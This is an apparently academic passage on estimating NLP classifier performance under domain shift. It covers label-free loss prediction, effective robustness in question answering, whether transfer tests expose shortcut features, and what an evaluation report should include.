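Because labels are expensive, researchers have tried to use unlabelled target texts to estimate the performance loss. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, did this for 23 kinds of review (21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and IMDB), which make 506 ordered pairs. They used recurrent networks, which preceded BERT. For each trained classifier, they measured the actual loss on several other labelled kinds of review and fitted a straight line relating it to a label-free measure of how different those reviews were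 from the training reviews. They could then estimate the loss on a new kind of review from the label-free measure alone.

They compared three families of measures:

- **Telling the corpora apart.** A second classifier tries to distinguish source texts from target texts, using either the texts themselves or the sentiment classifier's internal vectors. This is the estimate of distance that appears in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.
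- **Loss of confidence.** The average score of the predicted class on target texts is subtracted from the average on source texts, with or without temperature scaling.
- **Reverse classification.** The sentiment classifier labels the target texts, a new classifier trains on those labels, and its accuracy on held-out source texts indicates how good they were.

The table gives the average error of the predicted loss, in percentage points. For the last column, Elsahar and Gallé added a tag unrelated to sentiment to the start of every text, using one tag for source texts and another for target texts.

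| Method | Ordinary reviews | Reviews with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average loss | 5.20 | 4.35 |
| Telling the texts apart | 2.51 | 4.35 |
| Telling the internal vectors apart | 2.15 | 4.60 |
| Loss of confidence, temperature-scaled | 2.67 | 2.81 |
| Reverse classification | 2.88 | 3.63 |

An average error of 2.15 points is about as good as labelling a random sample of 200 target texts, which typically gives an error of 2.3 points when accuracy is 80%. But the tags made the method worse than guessing, because it responds to any difference between the corpora, including differences that don't affect the classifier's decisions. Length is a natural tag, since it alone nearly separates long reviews from one-line comments. Unlike a labelled sample, the method would also have to extrapolate to short texts, because nearly all the points used to fit its line come from full-length product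 reviews.

### Predicting from the in-domain score

A simpler predictor is the in-domain score. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, and on 15 other datasets. They plotted each model's average score on the other datasets against its SQuAD score, using the logit scale, which replaces a score p with log(p/(1 − p)) and so stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The fully fine-tuned models lay close to a straight line, regardless of architecture or size.

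In an invented example, the line logit(target) = 0.7·logit(source) − 0.4 predicts target scores of 64%, 76% and 84% for source scores of 80%, 90% and 95%. Awadalla and colleagues call a model's distance above such a line its effective robustness. A model that scored 80% on the source and 72% on the target would have an effective robustness of 8 points.

Models stayed on the line when trained with methods advertised as improving robustness or with methods that train only a small share of the weights. The exceptions were models that had seen few or no SQuAD examples. Prompted models, with or without worked examples, lay well above the line, as did models fine-tuned on a few examples to generate the answer as text. Among these fine-tuned models, GPT-type models lost effective robustness as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model prompted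 with examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD but did no better on the other datasets. These models are now several generations old.

The line seems to conflict with McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs of BERT, whose in-domain scores barely predicted their behaviour on HANS, but both results can be right. Awadalla and colleagues compared models of very different quality, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, and a much better model tends to do better on every dataset. McCoy's runs had nearly the same in-domain score, so they differed too little in quality to show such a trend. HANS also targets particular shortcuts, which the question-answering datasets do not. The in-domain score can therefore help someone choose between a weak and a strong model, but not between two nearly equal ones. Fitting the line also requires labelled target texts on which to score other models.

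### Newer tests of label-free prediction

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods for predicting model performance, using 29 target datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it used rank correlation to measure how closely each method's ranking of the models matched their true ranking. The methods did well on photographs with artificial blur or noise, which earlier work had mostly used for testing, but much worse on natural differences. Only two of the datasets contain text. The average correlation was 0.245 on Amazon reviews by writers not seen in training and 0.115 on Civil Comments.

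Those averages conceal large differences between methods.

| Method | Amazon | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Share of texts above a confidence threshold | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Difference in average confidence | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| Separation of the predicted classes | 0.07 | −0.85 |

Researchers have observed in many collections of models that the rate at which two models agree on new texts rises and falls with their accuracy. One method of predicting accuracy on target texts relies on this regularity. Another method uses the classifier's confidence. If in-domain accuracy is 92%, the threshold is set at the confidence level that 92% of source texts exceed. The predicted accuracy is the share of target texts that exceed the same threshold, so if 80% do, the predicted accuracy is 80%.

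Both methods fail when classifiers make the same errors with high confidence. If a film-review classifier has learned to rely on length, it and its retrained copies will label every one-line comment "favourable". Confidence and agreement will both be high, but accuracy will only equal the share of comments that are favourable. Yu and colleagues suggest this explanation for their worst results, which came from image datasets with a strong shortcut. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, models had learned to link blond hair with women and confidently misclassified blond men.

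A developer with one classifier and several possible uses needs to predict where it will work best. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested such predictions on tweets from 15 American cities, labelled offensive or not, and on Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. They trained or prompted a second model to predict which texts the classifier would get wrong, then ranked the cities and the categories by their number of predicted errors. The table shows the average rank correlation between the predicted and true rankings.

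| Error predictor | Tweets, by city | Reviews, by category |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Linear model on word pairs | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The best predictor for tweets was useless for reviews. Rammouz and colleagues attribute the weaker results on reviews to how similar the categories were. Accuracy varied between categories with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 points between cities, so small errors in the estimates were enough to put the categories in the wrong order. When they widened the differences artificially, the correlations rose. Part of the supposedly true order is also due to chance, because each category had at most 3,000 reviews. At that sample size, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of at least 0.8 points, more than half the standard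 deviation between categories.

Label-free estimates can help a developer decide which target corpus to label first when the corpora differ a lot. They can't replace the labels, because the shortcuts that cause the worst failures can also make the estimates too optimistic.

### Whether a transfer test reveals a shortcut

Researchers often treat a good score on another corpus as evidence that a classifier has learned the task itself. That inference fails if both corpora contain the same shortcut. Suppose short reviews tend to be favourable in the source corpus, and on a streaming site 85% of short comments and 15% of long ones are favourable. A classifier that judges by length alone scores 85% on the site. Its source drop, the fall from its score on the source corpus, is small. Its target drop, the gap between its score and that of a classifier trained on the site's comments, may also be small,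 because that classifier could learn the same rule.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined how often this matters in question answering. They ranked popular models trained on SQuAD, along with some of their own, by their scores on each of five other datasets, and separately by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's held-out questions into those the shortcut answers correctly and those it doesn't, and calculated the relative fall in accuracy from the first group to the second.

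Kendall's τ measures how closely each test set's ranking of the models matches the shortcut ranking. It is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA, τ was at least 0.75. For SQuAD's own in-domain test it was 0.70, meaning that 85% of pairs were in the same order as in the shortcut ranking. For SearchQA it was 0.25, and for NaturalQuestions 0.09, little better than a random order. Picking the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model. This could happen on NewsQA despite its high τ because the rankings agreed mostly about the weaker models. The rankings cover few models, so the correlations are uncertain.

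Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the datasets share shortcuts by training a RoBERTa-large model on each one and measuring its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. The average fall in accuracy was 3.2% for the model trained on SQuAD itself, between 2.8% and 3.2% for those trained on AdversarialQA, NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, and 15% to 16% for those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA. Models trained on the other datasets had therefore picked up the same shortcuts, and the TriviaQA and SearchQA models relied on them much more. Although TriviaQA was among the worst datasets for training models to avoid shortcuts, it was among the best for exposing them, so a corpus can be useful for testing even if it is poor for training.

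This evidence comes from question answering, where researchers have documented more shortcuts than in most tasks. The method also applies to text classification, where Baillargeon and Lamontagne compare matched and reversed texts to test whether a classifier relies on length. The length-only classifier with an overall score of 85% would get all the matched comments right and none of the reversed ones. Such a comparison can only find shortcuts that somebody has thought of, whereas a transfer test can also reveal an unknown shortcut if it happens to fail on the target corpus.

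### What a report should state

Hupkes and colleagues' survey of generalisation research classifies experiments on five axes: the motivation, the type of generalisation, the type of data shift, the source of that shift, and its locus, meaning the stage of training or testing at which it occurs. These axes, which Calderon and colleagues also list, describe what an experiment tested, but a reader also needs to know how well the results support the conclusion. The table covers both, with invented entries for the film-review classifier.

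| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Motivation | To decide whether a classifier trained on reviews can sort a site's comments |
| Type of generalisation | Same task and language, different kind of text |
| Corpora | 50,000 reviews, labelled by star rating; 200 comments, drawn at random from one month and labelled by two reviewers |
| Class definition | Favourable if the writer liked the film overall, in both corpora |
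| Type of shift | Shorter texts; 70% favourable instead of 50%; labels from reviewers instead of writers |
| Source of the shift | Natural; nobody edited or selected the comments |
| Locus of the shift | Between fine-tuning and testing; the comments are newer than the pretraining data |
| Training runs | Five seeds, scoring 74% to 84% on the comments; run chosen by accuracy on reviews |
| Baselines | 92% on reviews, 80% on comments, 83% for a classifier trained on 2,000 other comments |
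| Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 | 128 of 140 favourable and 32 of 60 unfavourable comments correct |
| Ranking and calibration | AUROC and calibration error, overall and by length |
| Uncertainty | 80%, plus or minus 5.5 points |
| Length bands | 31 of 50 correct under ten words, 129 of 150 above |
| Suspected shortcuts | Accuracy on comments that follow and that break the source's link between length and label |
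| Label quality | Agreement between reviewers, and accuracy after relabelling |

Raw counts are the most important results to report. From counts such as 128 of 140 and 32 of 60, a reader can calculate accuracy, precision, F1 and both error rates, with a margin of error for each, and can recalculate precision for a site with a different class balance. A paper also needs to give the threshold and explain how it was chosen, because results from a threshold set on reviews are relevant to a different practical question than results from one set on a separate sample of comments.

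A prompted language model may have no source corpus on which to measure a source drop, and if the developer has not published the training data, outsiders cannot rule out that it included the test texts. The report should then give the exact prompt, model version and test date, and the test should, where possible, use target texts written after the model's training ended.
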